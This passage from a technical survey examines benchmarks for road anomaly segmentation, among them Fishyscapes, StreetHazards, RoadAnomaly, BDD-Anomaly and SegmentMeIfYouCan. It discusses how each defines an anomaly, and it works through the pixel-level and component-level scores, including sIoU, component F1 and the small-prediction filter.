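In one experiment, Tian and colleagues trained PEBAL with a randomly chosen 1% of the COCO classes, which is a single class and could be something as irrelevant as laptops or dining tables. On the public validation images, average AP on Static was still 85.8%, compared with 92.1% for the full version. The detector therefore needs hardly any variety in the objects it is trained with. AP on the real images also held up, at 53.6% compared with 58.8%, so it must have learned something that carries over to real objects,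 and not only how to recognise pasting.

Newer detectors have almost closed the gap on Fishyscapes. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 95.3% on Static and 93.1% on Lost & Found. Its FPR95 is lower on the real images of Lost & Found (0.06%) than on Static (0.27%).

### Simulated streets and generated objects

StreetHazards (2019) avoids the visible seams of pasting by rendering the object and the street together in the driving simulator CARLA. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, describes it as one half of a benchmark called CAOS, alongside the real images of BDD-Anomaly. StreetHazards contains hundreds of different anomalies, far more than anyone had staged on a road, and the simulator can reproduce any scene exactly. The lighting on the objects is right, but the whole street is artificial, so a detector trained on Cityscapes would face a large domain shift even in images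 without anomalies. Each new object also needs a 3D model, and the objects' sizes and poses are partly random, so not all of them look plausible.

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used diffusion models, which generate images from text descriptions. In the most common technique, inpainting, the model redraws only a chosen part of a photograph. de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, built a pipeline called POC that works as follows:

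1. A segmentation model that accepts text prompts finds "the road", and the program picks a random region on it.
2. The diffusion model Stable Diffusion redraws this region from a prompt such as "A good photo of a cat".
3. The segmentation model looks for the cat and outlines it, which provides the label. If it finds no cat, the program discards the image.
4. The program blends the new object into the original photograph, keeping nearby shadows and reflections.

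The team also inserted generated cars, people and other known objects. A detector that only recognises generated pixels will flag these too and lose precision. This guards against the problem that embedding density had with Fishyscapes Web.

They then put the same 25 types of anomaly into three sets of backgrounds: Cityscapes, Indian streets, and streets at night or in bad weather. Mask2Anomaly, a detector trained on pasted COCO objects, had an AP of 93.9% on Cityscapes, 85.5% on Indian streets and 72.8% on streets at night or in bad weather. The types of object were the same, so the backgrounds must account for most of the fall. Anomaly scores were high for anomalous pixels in all three sets, but they rose for normal pixels in the less familiar images. This supports the view that unfamiliar streets caused many of the errors on Fishyscapes Lost & Found.

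De Jorge and colleagues conclude that a test set should have no domain shift, because in practice vehicles will drive in places that their training data covers well. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, instead want tests with fog, sandstorms and darkness. They generate objects with a diffusion model for training, but their test set, ComsAmy, consists of 468 real images from the web, since they consider synthetic anomalies too far from real applications. Testing unfamiliar objects separately from unfamiliar surroundings helps explain why a detector fails. But cars do encounter snow and new asphalt, and a benchmark confined to familiar streets would not have revealed PEBAL's collapse on RoadObstacle21.

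*ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates the street as well as the anomalies. A diffusion model draws the scene in a chosen kind of weather, using a map of where the road, buildings and other classes should be. A second component then chooses plausible places for the anomalies and draws them, making distant ones smaller. The test set has 1,200 images with 93 types of anomaly, in settings that include tunnels and petrol stations. The team selected these images from the 10,230 they had made for training, so the set is not a fair test for a detector trained on all of that data.

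### Do the rankings match?

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023). They inpainted 42 kinds of object, such as armchairs and zebras, into Cityscapes images. They then ran 40 segmentation networks on these images and on the real images of RoadAnomaly21, using two simple anomaly scores based on the networks' outputs. On 656 generated images that people had selected for realism, AP, AUROC and FPR95 each correlated at about 0.8 with their values on the real images. The correlation was somewhat weaker on the full set of 23,040 generated images.

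They also inpainted cars, and the networks responded to these much as they do to real cars. This is good evidence that an ordinary segmentation network does not treat pixels as anomalous just because they are generated. The evidence is weaker for detectors trained on pasted objects, which may have learned to detect signs of editing.

For such detectors the rankings match badly. Liu and colleagues tested four of them on ClimaOoD and on four sets of real images. The table shows their AP in per cent, before any training on ClimaOoD:

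| Detector | ClimaOoD (generated) | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | RoadAnomaly | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 80.5 | 74.5 | 87.2 | 90.3 | 80.1 |
| RPL | 77.3 | 70.6 | 71.6 | 88.5 | 96.7 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 59.0 | 69.5 | 80.1 | 95.5 | 92.8 |
| RbA | 51.0 | 78.3 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 98.4 |

RbA ranks last on the generated images and first on three of the four real sets. The rank correlations between ClimaOoD and the real sets are −0.2, −0.4, 0 and −0.8, in column order. These numbers are very uncertain because they come from only four detectors. UNO's last place on RoadObstacle21 is also doubtful, since Shoeb and colleagues list UNO at 93.2%, but RbA is ahead of UNO and Mask2Anomaly in their list too.

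The ranking of two methods also reversed between Fishyscapes Static and Fishyscapes Lost & Found. When de Jorge and colleagues trained RPL and RbA with pasted COCO objects, RPL led on Static by 89.6% to 72.2%, while RbA led on Lost & Found by 70.9% to 58.4%.

These results may be compatible with those of Loiseau and colleagues. Their 40 networks ranged from small, old models to large, recent ones, and differences that big are likely to show up on almost any reasonable test. The four detectors in the table are all strong, and differences in how they react to generated images can easily outweigh differences in how well they find real objects. Synthetic sets can help weed out weak models and test one factor at a time, as de Jorge and colleagues did with the streets, but choosing between two good detectors still requires real images.

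## RoadAnomaly and BDD-Anomaly: what counts as an anomaly

People who paste objects into Cityscapes scenes can choose only objects that belong to no Cityscapes class. With real photographs, someone has to decide whether each thing already in the picture is an anomaly. RoadAnomaly and BDD-Anomaly, both from 2019, define anomalies differently, and researchers still disagree about what should count as one.

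### Web photographs and withheld classes

Lis, Nakka and colleagues built RoadAnomaly for *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) because they wanted more variety than Lost and Found offered. They collected 60 photographs from the web showing animals, rocks, lost tyres, bins and construction equipment on or near a road. They scaled the images to 1280 × 720 pixels and outlined the objects by hand, using the GrabCut algorithm to speed up the work. In RoadAnomaly, an object is an anomaly if the segmentation network was not trained on its class.

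RoadAnomaly has only 60 images, and *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021), which introduced SynBoost, left it out of its main experiments for that reason. Shoeb and colleagues left it out of their survey because many of the photographs were taken from heights and angles that a car's camera would not have. Chan and colleagues rebuilt it as RoadAnomaly21. They removed poor images and labelling mistakes, introduced a void label and added 68 new photographs to reach 100, so only about half of the original 60 seem to remain.

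*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) built BDD-Anomaly from BDD100K, an American driving dataset with 8,000 images labelled pixel by pixel in 18 classes. It treated three of the rarer classes (motorcycle, train and bicycle) as anomalies instead of looking for strange objects, so it needed no new labels. Every image containing one of these classes went into the test set. The split was 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing. The test images include night, rain and snow.

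Another argument for this design is that a network trained on BDD-Anomaly's 6,280 training images has no labelled example of any anomaly, whereas a detector trained on Lost and Found has already been trained on most of the object types in the test set. The anomalous objects are also larger, filling 0.83% of the image on average compared with 0.11% in Lost and Found.

BDD100K as a whole has 10,229 bicycles, 4,296 motorcycles and 180 trains. If the test images have a similar mix, a BDD-Anomaly score mostly reflects performance on bicycles. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that the original class labels are still available, so anyone can score the three classes separately.

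The best detector in the original tests measured how familiar each pixel was by the network's largest output before softmax. Its AP was 5.4%, where chance is about 1%, and its FPR95 was 14.0%. Hendrycks and colleagues scored each image separately and averaged the results instead of pooling all pixels, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from most other benchmarks. More recent work mostly uses other datasets. Xia and colleagues list StreetHazards, the simulated half of the same benchmark, among the widely used datasets, but not BDD-Anomaly.

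### Known objects labelled as unknown

One reason is that Cityscapes has classes for bicycles, motorcycles and trains. If a network trained on Cityscapes confidently and correctly labels a bicycle in a BDD-Anomaly image, the bicycle gets a low anomaly score, and the benchmark counts every pixel of it as a miss. A network that recognizes these classes better therefore does worse on the benchmark. Chan and colleagues refused to run experiments on the dataset because its objects are "not strictly unknown" to such networks. They also found ordinary objects that the annotators had wrongly marked as trains or bicycles.

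The objection holds for networks trained on Cityscapes, but not for a network trained only on the 6,280 training images that Hendrycks and colleagues set aside. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) measured the effect of this difference, though not on road scenes. Detectors scored 0.326, worse than guessing, when the "unknown" was a class the network had learned, and 0.911 on the same class after the network was fine-tuned without it. BDD-Anomaly is therefore a fair test for networks trained only on its own training images, but nearly meaningless for networks that have already learned its anomaly classes. The labelling mistakes and the narrow choice of three classes are problems in both cases.

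Image classification has had the same problem. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that popular test sets of supposedly unknown images contain classes from ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class photo collection used to train the classifiers. An earlier team checked samples from these test sets by hand, but the 11 cleaned samples together contain only 2,715 images.

The dispute over Lost and Found looks similar but has a different cause. Chan and colleagues call its labels inconsistent because children count as anomalies while other people do not. That is wrong if the labels are meant to mark unknown classes, but Pinggera and colleagues were labelling hazards, and a child in the road is a hazard. Leaving out adults is harder to defend on those grounds.

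### Seen in training, but without a name

Some objects appear in the training images but belong to none of the classes the network learns. Cityscapes streets contain wheeled bins, for example, but none of the 19 classes covers them. Because such objects are already in the training data, Chan and colleagues say that the void regions containing them are not strictly anomalies.

RoadAnomaly nonetheless counts bins as anomalies. When Lis and colleagues ran their detector on Lost and Found, it flagged a rubbish container beside the road. They considered this a valid detection, but it counted as a false alarm under the Lost and Found labels.

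Hendrycks and colleagues in effect used these unnamed pixels as examples of the unknown, by taking the probability of the "background" class as the anomaly score. Its AP on BDD-Anomaly was 1.1%, about chance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) suggests why with a small experiment. A classifier was trained on keyboards and porcupines, plus an extra "unknown" class made of cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An extra class seems to teach the network what the examples in that class look like, but not much about unfamiliarity in general.

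### Three definitions and a rickshaw

Behind these disputes are three definitions:

- **Unknown class:** the object fits no class in the training labels. Blum, Hendrycks, Chan and their colleagues all use this.
- **Rare example:** the object belongs to a known class but looks unusual. This is Shoeb and colleagues' sense of "anomaly".
- **Obstacle:** the object is on the road, whatever it is. Lost and Found comes close to this, and SegmentMeIfYouCan gave it a separate track.

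| Object | Unknown class | Rare example | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer in the lane | yes | no | yes |
| Deer on the verge | yes | no | no |
| Tree lying across the road | no | arguably | yes |
| Car in a new colour, parked off the road | no | yes | no |
| Rickshaw in the lane | yes, unless it counts as a car | yes, if it counts as a car | yes |

The fallen tree is an example from *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025), which classifies it as an obstacle rather than an anomaly because vegetation is a known class and only the tree's position is odd. Under the unknown-class definition, a detector is not penalized for ignoring the tree, even if the segmentation network has labelled it road. Ordinary mIoU is also unlikely to reveal the labelling mistake, since Cityscapes has few fallen trees.

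The same definition treats some fairly harmless errors as complete misses. Lis and colleagues show cases where the network labelled animals as people and their detector then failed to flag them. They argue that the system still registers the obstacle, which is mostly right for an animal, because a car should brake for a person too. Their other example is more worrying, because the network labelled a load of hay in transit as vegetation, which a car's software may treat as stationary.

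If anomalies are defined as rare examples, flagging an oddly painted car counts as a correct detection rather than a false positive, even when the network labelled the car correctly and nobody needed the warning. The detector of Lis and colleagues flagged an unusual fence and a dark sky. They considered these errors, but this definition would accept them. The definition also excludes wholly new categories and leaves unclear how rare an example must be.

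The obstacle definition spares annotators most of these decisions, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of object. A detector can get a perfect score without distinguishing a deer from a parked car, although, as Shoeb and colleagues note, avoiding an animal requires a different response from avoiding lost cargo. The definition also excludes a deer on the verge, even though it may enter the lane a second later.

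A detector's score on the rickshaw depends on how the annotator labels it. Suppose the rickshaw covers 10,000 pixels and the detector flags them all. Those pixels count as true positives if the annotator decides that a rickshaw fits no Cityscapes class, and as false positives if the annotator decides that it is a kind of car. If the annotator marks it void, the pixels don't affect the score. Chan and colleagues mention cars, vans and rickshaws as an example of a fuzzy border, yet they count the rickshaw as an anomaly in RoadAnomaly21.

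Whether a rickshaw counts as a rare example depends on geography, since rickshaws are unusual in Stuttgart but ordinary in Delhi. It is easier to label as an obstacle, because it counts if it is in the lane and is marked void if it is parked beside the road. But a detector that flags it as an obstacle may not distinguish it from a car.

Border cases also affect the results. In the 2021 tests on RoadAnomaly21, the best detector had an FPR95 of 7.2% on images with only animals and 17.8% on images with only unknown vehicles, such as rickshaws, jet skis and carriages. The void classifier did worse on animals (66.9%) than on vehicles (39.2%), perhaps because the void regions of Cityscapes contain more things that resemble vehicles than animals. Detectors have since raised AP on the full set above 95%, but a benchmark with a different mix of animals and vehicles could still rank them differently.

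### How newer datasets write the rule

Recent datasets deal with borders by making void do more of the work. In RoadAnomaly21, mountains, water and street lights are void, as are cases where a strong domain shift makes the class unclear. Xia and colleagues went further with ComsAmy in 2025. They label an object as an anomaly only if it meets three conditions:

1. It belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes.
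2. It is in the driving area or could move into it.
3. It is large or heavy enough for a collision to affect the car.

An object that meets only the first condition is void. Examples are a roadside billboard and a small twig on the road. The deer on the verge counts as an anomaly because it can move, which fixes a gap in the obstacle definition.

This rule is the most sensible of the written ones, because it considers danger as well as novelty and still uses the class list. However, false alarms on void pixels don't lower a detector's score, so one that flags every billboard scores as well as one that flags none, even though the car might brake for each billboard. The fallen tree still doesn't count as an anomaly. The second and third conditions also require annotators to guess how an object might move and how much it weighs, and two annotators may well guess differently.

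Shoeb and colleagues also say that there is no universally accepted definition of "out-of-distribution". Huang and colleagues find that work on single images uses "anomaly" for new categories, while work on video often uses it for strange behaviour, such as traffic violations. Their survey is not quite consistent about the term. They say that the fallen tree is not an anomaly, but their classification of anomalies includes objects that are abnormal because of where they are, such as obstacles on the road.

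### Whether anything is still unseen

All of these rules compare an object with the labels used to train the segmentation network. But that network usually starts from a backbone, a large component that turns images into features and has already been trained on other pictures, which may include the supposed anomalies. ImageNet-1k, for example, has classes for rickshaws, mountain bikes and bullet trains. In a different experiment in the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues used a backbone pretrained on ImageNet-1k and avoided this problem by picking 20 unknown classes that do not occur in it. They report no such check for BDD-Anomaly.

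It is almost impossible to check whether a backbone trained on web images has already seen the kinds of object it is tested on. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with an older test that distorts images with blur, compression and the like. Web-scale training data already contain these distortions, so a high score may mean that a model copes well with unfamiliar images or just that it has seen the distortions in training. The paper therefore introduces six new distortions. New kinds of object are harder to invent, and RoadAnomaly's photographs came from the web, so a backbone may have trained on the test images themselves.

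Some recent detectors rely on this prior knowledge. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, use CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web. They align the segmentation network's features with CLIP's representations of the names of known classes, which helps suppress false alarms in the background. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* also uses CLIP to check candidate anomalies, and describes its method as needing "no OOD supervision". Nobody trained the detector on labelled outliers, but CLIP's training data would have included images of possible anomalies, such as deer.

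Still, a model can encounter an object in training without learning that it is outside the class list. Shoeb and colleagues tested this, though it was not really their aim, with DINOv2, a backbone pretrained on a huge image collection without labels. They scored anomalies by how evenly the segmentation network spread its probabilities over the known classes. On the NoKnown subset of Lost and Found, the AP of this score was 36.9% before training with COCO objects as outliers and 85.4% after. Such a large gain suggests that pretraining alone had not made the obstacles stand out from the known classes in the network's output. Shoeb and colleagues also ask whether objects shown to a model as outliers are still out-of-distribution.

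Good features can make anomalies easier to separate from ordinary objects, though. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, left pretrained models unchanged and measured how far new inputs lay from ordinary ones in the models' feature space. Across 59 combinations of model and task, in vision and language, as the features got better, detection improved and the choice between the two detectors mattered less. A backbone pretrained on many images of rickshaws may be better at separating them from cars, which a driving system needs to do.

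"Unseen" therefore has a narrower meaning than it did in 2019. It now means that the object has no label in the driving task. A high score on RoadAnomaly shows that a detector can separate the Cityscapes classes from objects such as deer and tyres, which are common on the web. It is much weaker evidence that the detector can do the same for objects that are also new to the backbone.

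## SegmentMeIfYouCan: two tracks and object-level scores

Chan and colleagues gave SegmentMeIfYouCan two tracks instead of trying to settle what counts as an anomaly. One track covers objects of unknown classes and the other covers anything lying on the road, and each has its own images and ranking. They also added scores that count objects instead of pixels. The team came from universities in Wuppertal, Lausanne and Zurich, and included makers of Fishyscapes, RoadAnomaly and the road inpainting detector.

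### RoadAnomaly21: anomalies anywhere in the scene

The anomaly track has 100 images with 26 types of anomaly and 262 components. The team collected openly licensed street pictures from the web between August 2019 and August 2021, with no objects placed for the benchmark, and resized and cropped them to 1280 × 720 or 2048 × 1024 pixels. No two images show the same scene. Fifty-nine images contain only animals as anomalies, 23 contain only unknown vehicles, 7 contain both, and 11 contain other things such as cones and tents.

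Web pictures are biased toward anomalies that are easy to see, because people tend to photograph and share those. This probably helps explain why anomalies cover so much of these images. The largest component has 883,319 pixels, more than a third of its image, and the smallest has 122.

Annotators gave every pixel one of three labels:

- **Not anomaly:** everything that fits the definition of one of the 19 Cityscapes classes.
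- **Anomaly:** objects of interest that cannot clearly be assigned to any of those classes.
- **Void:** other unknown things, mostly in the background, and ambiguous cases.

The phrase "of interest" gives the annotators considerable freedom. The *Segment Me If You Can* slides by Chan, Lis and colleagues show a horse-drawn carriage in a street. The carriage and its horses together form the anomaly. Parasols and a chair in the background are void, although Cityscapes has no class for them either. The gaps in the carriage are also void, so detectors don't have to trace every opening. At least three people reviewed each labelled image in both tracks.

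### RoadObstacle21: objects placed on the road

The obstacle track has 327 images with 31 types of object and 388 components. The team took 222 new photographs in Switzerland and Germany and added the 105 daylight images from the road inpainting paper. They placed objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on the road and photographed them from different distances. They used at most six frames from any video sequence, compared with 18 from one sequence in the Lost and Found dataset, and made sure the distance changed noticeably between frames.

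Here "not obstacle" means drivable road, including stains, cracks and patches that look different from the rest. Any object that the road visually surrounds is an obstacle, and everything outside the road is void. In an example from the slides, the annotators marked a basket as an obstacle and the gap in it as void.

Because almost all the normal pixels are road, the choice of roads matters a great deal. The images fall into seven groups:

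- a cracked road with snow beside it
- dark asphalt with leaves after rain
- gravel
- grey asphalt
- a motorway
- bricks
- a wet road reflecting the sun

The best detector in the 2021 tests was maximized entropy, which takes a network trained on Cityscapes and trains it further to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes when it is shown COCO images. Its AP was 98.6% on gravel but only 43.2% on the sunlit wet road.

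The obstacle track includes only objects that also count as anomalies, so that detectors built for unknown classes could enter both tracks. It therefore does not test whether a system finds familiar obstacles, such as a parked car or a fallen cyclist in the lane, although the written definition of an obstacle covers them.

A further 85 images show night scenes and extreme weather such as snowstorms. Chan and colleagues left them out of their main results because they differ so much from Cityscapes. Road inpainting did best on both kinds of scene, but its AP at night was only 51.2%. Maximized entropy reached 41.0% at night and 30.5% in snowstorms, compared with 85.1% on the 327 main images. The usual RoadObstacle21 scores seem to measure performance in daylight, since the seven groups above account for all 327 images and none is a night group. Shoeb and colleagues, however, describe the 327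 images as including night scenes.

### How teams submit results

Teams run their detectors on the public test images and submit the outputs, which the organisers score against hidden labels. The benchmark also provides labelled validation images for checking that the software works. The anomaly track has 10 of these, with 16 components, and the obstacle track has 30, with 45 components. Chan and colleagues advise against tuning a detector on them because they show too few kinds of road and obstacle.

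SegmentMeIfYouCan recommends a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes but allows any network and any training data, including images of outliers. The leaderboard therefore compares complete systems, and one entry may beat another because it has a better way of scoring anomalies, a larger network or more training data.

Object-level scores are computed from a binary mask rather than a score for each pixel. Teams may submit their own masks. Otherwise, the benchmark's software thresholds the pixel scores at the value that gives the best pixel-level F1 on the test labels, then deletes small regions.

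### From pixels to components

The software first groups the anomalous pixels in each label mask and each predicted mask into components. Two pixels belong to the same component if they touch at a side or a corner. A component only approximates an object, because sheep standing close together can form one component, and a pole in front of a horse can divide the horse into two.

The usual measure of how well a prediction fits an object is intersection over union (IoU). Let *k* be a true component, and let *P* be all the predicted components that overlap it, taken together. Then

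IoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |k ∪ P|

where the vertical bars mean the number of pixels. This measure gives odd results when one prediction covers several objects, because the pixels of one object count as errors for the others. The adjusted version, sIoU, leaves them out. If *A* is the set of pixels in all the other true components,

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) without A|

The numerator is the same and the denominator can only be smaller, so sIoU is never lower than IoU.

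Suppose two crates stand close together on the road, one covering 620 pixels and the other 320. A detector outputs a single 1,000-pixel region that covers both crates and 60 pixels of road between and around them.

| | Large crate | Small crate |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels covered | 620 of 620 | 320 of 320 |
| IoU | 620 / 1,000 = 62% | 320 / 1,000 = 32% |
| sIoU | 620 / (1,000 − 320) = 91% | 320 / (1,000 − 620) = 84% |

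The detector found every pixel of the small crate, but the crate's IoU is only 32%. A benchmark that required an IoU above 50% would count it as missed. With sIoU, the 60 pixels of road are the only error, and they count against both crates. In a real example from Chan and colleagues, one prediction covers two components with IoUs of 68.2% and 21.7% and sIoUs of 87.0% and 68.4%.

The adjustment comes from *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Colling and colleagues, 2018), a paper on estimating the quality of each predicted segment without using the labels. In one of its images, a traffic light divided the predicted area of "nature" into two pieces. The small piece had a very low IoU although the prediction was fine, because the true area was much larger. The adjusted IoU does not penalise a piece if other predicted pieces of the same class cover the rest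 of the true area. The paper computed it for predicted segments, while SegmentMeIfYouCan computes it for true ones.

Chan and colleagues argue that a car needs to know which regions to avoid more than how many separate objects they contain. This is reasonable for deciding whether to brake, but less convincing if the car has to track each object, since two dogs that form one region may run in different directions. Nekrasov and colleagues reject sIoU for this reason and use instance scores, which require a separate mask for each object. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024), however, uses the component scores for its anomaly segmentation task because pixel scores fail to evaluate small anomalies properly.

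### Component precision and component F1

Predictions that touch no true object don't count toward sIoU, so a detector can raise its average by flagging more of the image. On the obstacle track, embedding density had an average sIoU of 35.6%, compared with 16.6% for image resynthesis, the detector published with RoadAnomaly. But at an overlap threshold of 0.5, embedding density also produced 11,037 false components, while image resynthesis produced 773.

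The benchmark therefore also computes the precision of each predicted component *p*, which papers usually write as PPV:

precision(p) = pixels of p that lie on true components / all pixels of p

For the region covering the two crates, this is 940/1,000, or 94%. Average precision over components is just as misleading on its own, because it favours detectors that flag very little. On the NoKnown subset of Lost and Found, plain softmax had an average component precision of 62.2%, slightly better than road inpainting's 60.7%. But softmax missed 1,575 of the 1,709 components, while road inpainting missed 749.

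Component F1 combines the two kinds of error. For an overlap threshold τ:

1. A true component counts as found (TP) if its sIoU is above τ, and as missed (FN) otherwise.
2. A predicted component counts as false (FP) if its precision is τ or lower.
3. F1(τ) = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP).

The published number is the average of F1(τ) over eleven thresholds, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. In the crate example, both crates have an sIoU above 0.75 and the prediction is precise, so component F1 is 100%. If the benchmark used ordinary IoU, both crates would count as found only at the two lowest thresholds. At the next six, only the large crate would count, giving an F1 of 2/3, and at the last three neither would. The average would be (2 × 1 + 6 × 2/3 + 3 × 0) / 11, or 55%.

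The rule can penalize a detector more for including road than for missing part of an object. If a detector precisely marks only the head of a deer, the deer counts as missed, but there is no false component. If it marks a crate along with an area of road twice the crate's size, both sIoU and precision are 1/3. At a threshold of 0.5, the crate then counts as missed and the marked region also counts as a false component.

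A correct detection can break into several pieces without lowering its score, because sIoU considers the pieces together, but a false alarm in 20 pieces counts as 20 false components.

Published values of component F1 may not be comparable. Chan and colleagues give maximized entropy 54.2% on the obstacle track, while Shoeb and colleagues list 48.5%, although the AP, average sIoU and average precision are the same in both. The 2021 paper even has two values for this detector on the full anomaly track, 34.5% in its main results and 28.7% in its comparison of animals and vehicles. Different overlap thresholds could cause such differences, but neither publication explains them.

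### Why pixel and component scores disagree

Maximized entropy had an AP of 85.5% on the anomaly track, compared with 56.4% for the next detector, but its component F1 was only 34.5%. Most of the gap between its two scores comes from counting components instead of pixels, since its pixel-level F1 was 77.4% at the same threshold used for component F1. Part of the gap could also arise because AP covers all score thresholds while component F1 uses one.

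Suppose a test set contains a horse of 90,000 pixels and ten lost tyres of 1,000 pixels each, and a detector marks the horse perfectly but misses the tyres. Its pixel precision is 100% and its recall 90%, but it has found only one object out of eleven, so F1 over components is 2/(2 + 10), or 17%. If it also outputs 20 false specks of 500 pixels each, pixel precision is still 90%, while F1 over components falls to 2/(2 + 10 + 20), or 6%. Component sizes vary even more in RoadAnomaly21, where the largest component has 7,000 times as many pixels as the smallest.

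The counts for maximized entropy show which errors matter more on each track, at an overlap threshold of 0.5:

| | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|
| True components found | 147 | 211 |
| True components missed | 115 | 177 |
| False components | 421 | 158 |
| F1 | 35% | 56% |
| F1 if there were no false components | 72% | 70% |
| F1 if there were no misses | 55% | 83% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published counts. On the anomaly track, false components lower F1 more than misses do. There are over four false components per image, which makes sense because the detector has to handle shop fronts, trees and everything else in a street. On the obstacle track, where only the road is evaluated, misses lower F1 more.

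Newer detectors have much better scores, but the disagreement has not gone away. The table shows the six detectors with an AP above 90% in the obstacle-track results that Shoeb and colleagues collected in 2025, all of them trained with outlier images:

| Detector | AP | Average sIoU | Average component precision | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.1 | 53.3 | 59.1 | 57.4 |
| UEM | 94.4 | 57.9 | 41.2 | 43.3 |
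| Mask2Anomaly | 93.2 | 55.7 | 75.4 | 68.2 |
| UNO | 93.2 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 77.7 |
| EAM | 92.9 | 65.9 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| LR | 92.0 | 62.9 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

Ranking the six methods by component F1 nearly reverses their ranking by AP, with a rank correlation of −0.89. LR has the lowest AP and the highest component F1. It uses Segment Anything, a general model that divides an image into whole segments, which probably helps it avoid flagging scattered specks. UEM has the second-highest AP, but on average less than half of each region it flags is an obstacle.

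By contrast, Laskar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* that component F1 and AP agree. They built ISSU, a dataset of Indian streets with one test set of single images and another of video frames. A straight line fitted to their detectors' component F1 and AP scores explained 84% of the variation on one test set and 86% on the other. They suggest that the two scores agree because the anomalies in ISSU vary so much in size.

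Their plots seem to cover only the results for anomalies anywhere in the scene. They also scored the detectors on the road alone, where AP and component F1 no longer agree. Their tables give a rank correlation of about −0.2 between the two scores for the eleven detectors that they trained on Cityscapes and tested on the single images. PixOOD had the highest AP, 92.3%, with a component F1 of 28.0%, while UNO had the highest component F1, 38.5%, with an AP of 66.3%. Even in the full scene, RbA and UNO had nearly equal AP (56.4% and 55.5%) but component F1 of 9.6% and 27.8%.

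The scores can correlate strongly overall despite these reversals. If a group of detectors includes very weak ones, they rank at the bottom on both scores, which makes the scores appear to agree. AP is good enough for separating weak detectors from strong ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two strong detectors finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

The best AP scores are also close to the maximum. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, September 2026) reports an AP of 95.5% on the obstacle track, just above RbA's 95.1%, and 95.9% on the anomaly track, just below the 96.3% it lists for UNO. Component F1 scores are much lower. The highest that Laskar and colleagues list are 60.9% on the anomaly track and 75.0% on the obstacle track, and the 2026 detector from He and colleagues reaches 48.7% and 70.1%. *SAFe* gives only AP and FPR95 for SegmentMeIfYouCan, but it scores individual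 objects on OoDIS.

### Deleting small predictions

When the benchmark's software makes the masks, it deletes every predicted component smaller than 500 pixels (about 22 × 22) on the anomaly track and 50 pixels (about 7 × 7) on the obstacle track. Chan and colleagues say that this filter is meant to reduce false components and that they based its limits on the smallest true ones. The filter is optional, but they recommend it to teams that have no better way to clean up their masks. They also published results without it because they had set the limits with knowledge of the hidden labels.

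This kind of score is hard to use without some such cleaning. Counting every component equally keeps small obstacles from being ignored, but it also penalizes one stray pixel as much as a large false detection. Without the filter, an ensemble of segmentation networks produced 1,528,861 false components on the 100 images of the anomaly track and had a component F1 of 0.0%.

But the limits are higher than the stated reason would suggest. The smallest true component has 122 pixels on the anomaly track and 18 on the obstacle track, so the filter would delete a perfect mask of either. A larger, less accurate prediction would survive, but it could not score well. If an object has *s* pixels and the smallest permitted prediction has *m*, then

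sIoU ≤ s / m

unless the prediction also covers a neighbouring object. For the smallest obstacle, the limit is 18/50, or 36%. It can count as found at the three lowest overlap thresholds and at none of the other eight, where the oversized prediction would also be a false component. For the smallest anomaly the limit is 122/500, or 24.4%. This is below the lowest threshold, so a detector that relies on the filter can never get credit for finding it.

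On RoadAnomaly21 the filter made almost no difference to most detectors, and maximized entropy's component F1 was 34.5% with it and 34.4% without. On the obstacle track the effect was large. Without the filter, this detector's false components rose from 158 to 758 at an overlap threshold of 0.5, and its component F1 fell from 54.2% to 30.3%. The table shows component F1 in per cent for the three best detectors of 2021:

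| Detector | RoadObstacle21, filtered | RoadObstacle21, unfiltered | NoKnown, filtered | NoKnown, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 54.2 | 30.3 | 55.0 | 32.7 |
| SynBoost | 40.4 | 19.2 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Road inpainting | 40.2 | 9.3 | 56.9 | 25.2 |

On RoadObstacle21, SynBoost and road inpainting are level when the filter is applied, but SynBoost scores twice as high without it. On the NoKnown subset of Lost and Found, removing the filter reverses the order of all three detectors. Road inpainting falls from first to last because its false components increase from 646 to 4,852, while SynBoost's increase only from 230 to 535. A ranking by component F1 therefore depends partly on how many small components the benchmark removes from each detector's output.

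Small differences between the filtered and unfiltered results are less reliable. The void classifier has 350 false components on RoadObstacle21 with the filter and only 123 without it. Removing a filter cannot make predictions disappear, so something else must have changed between the two runs.

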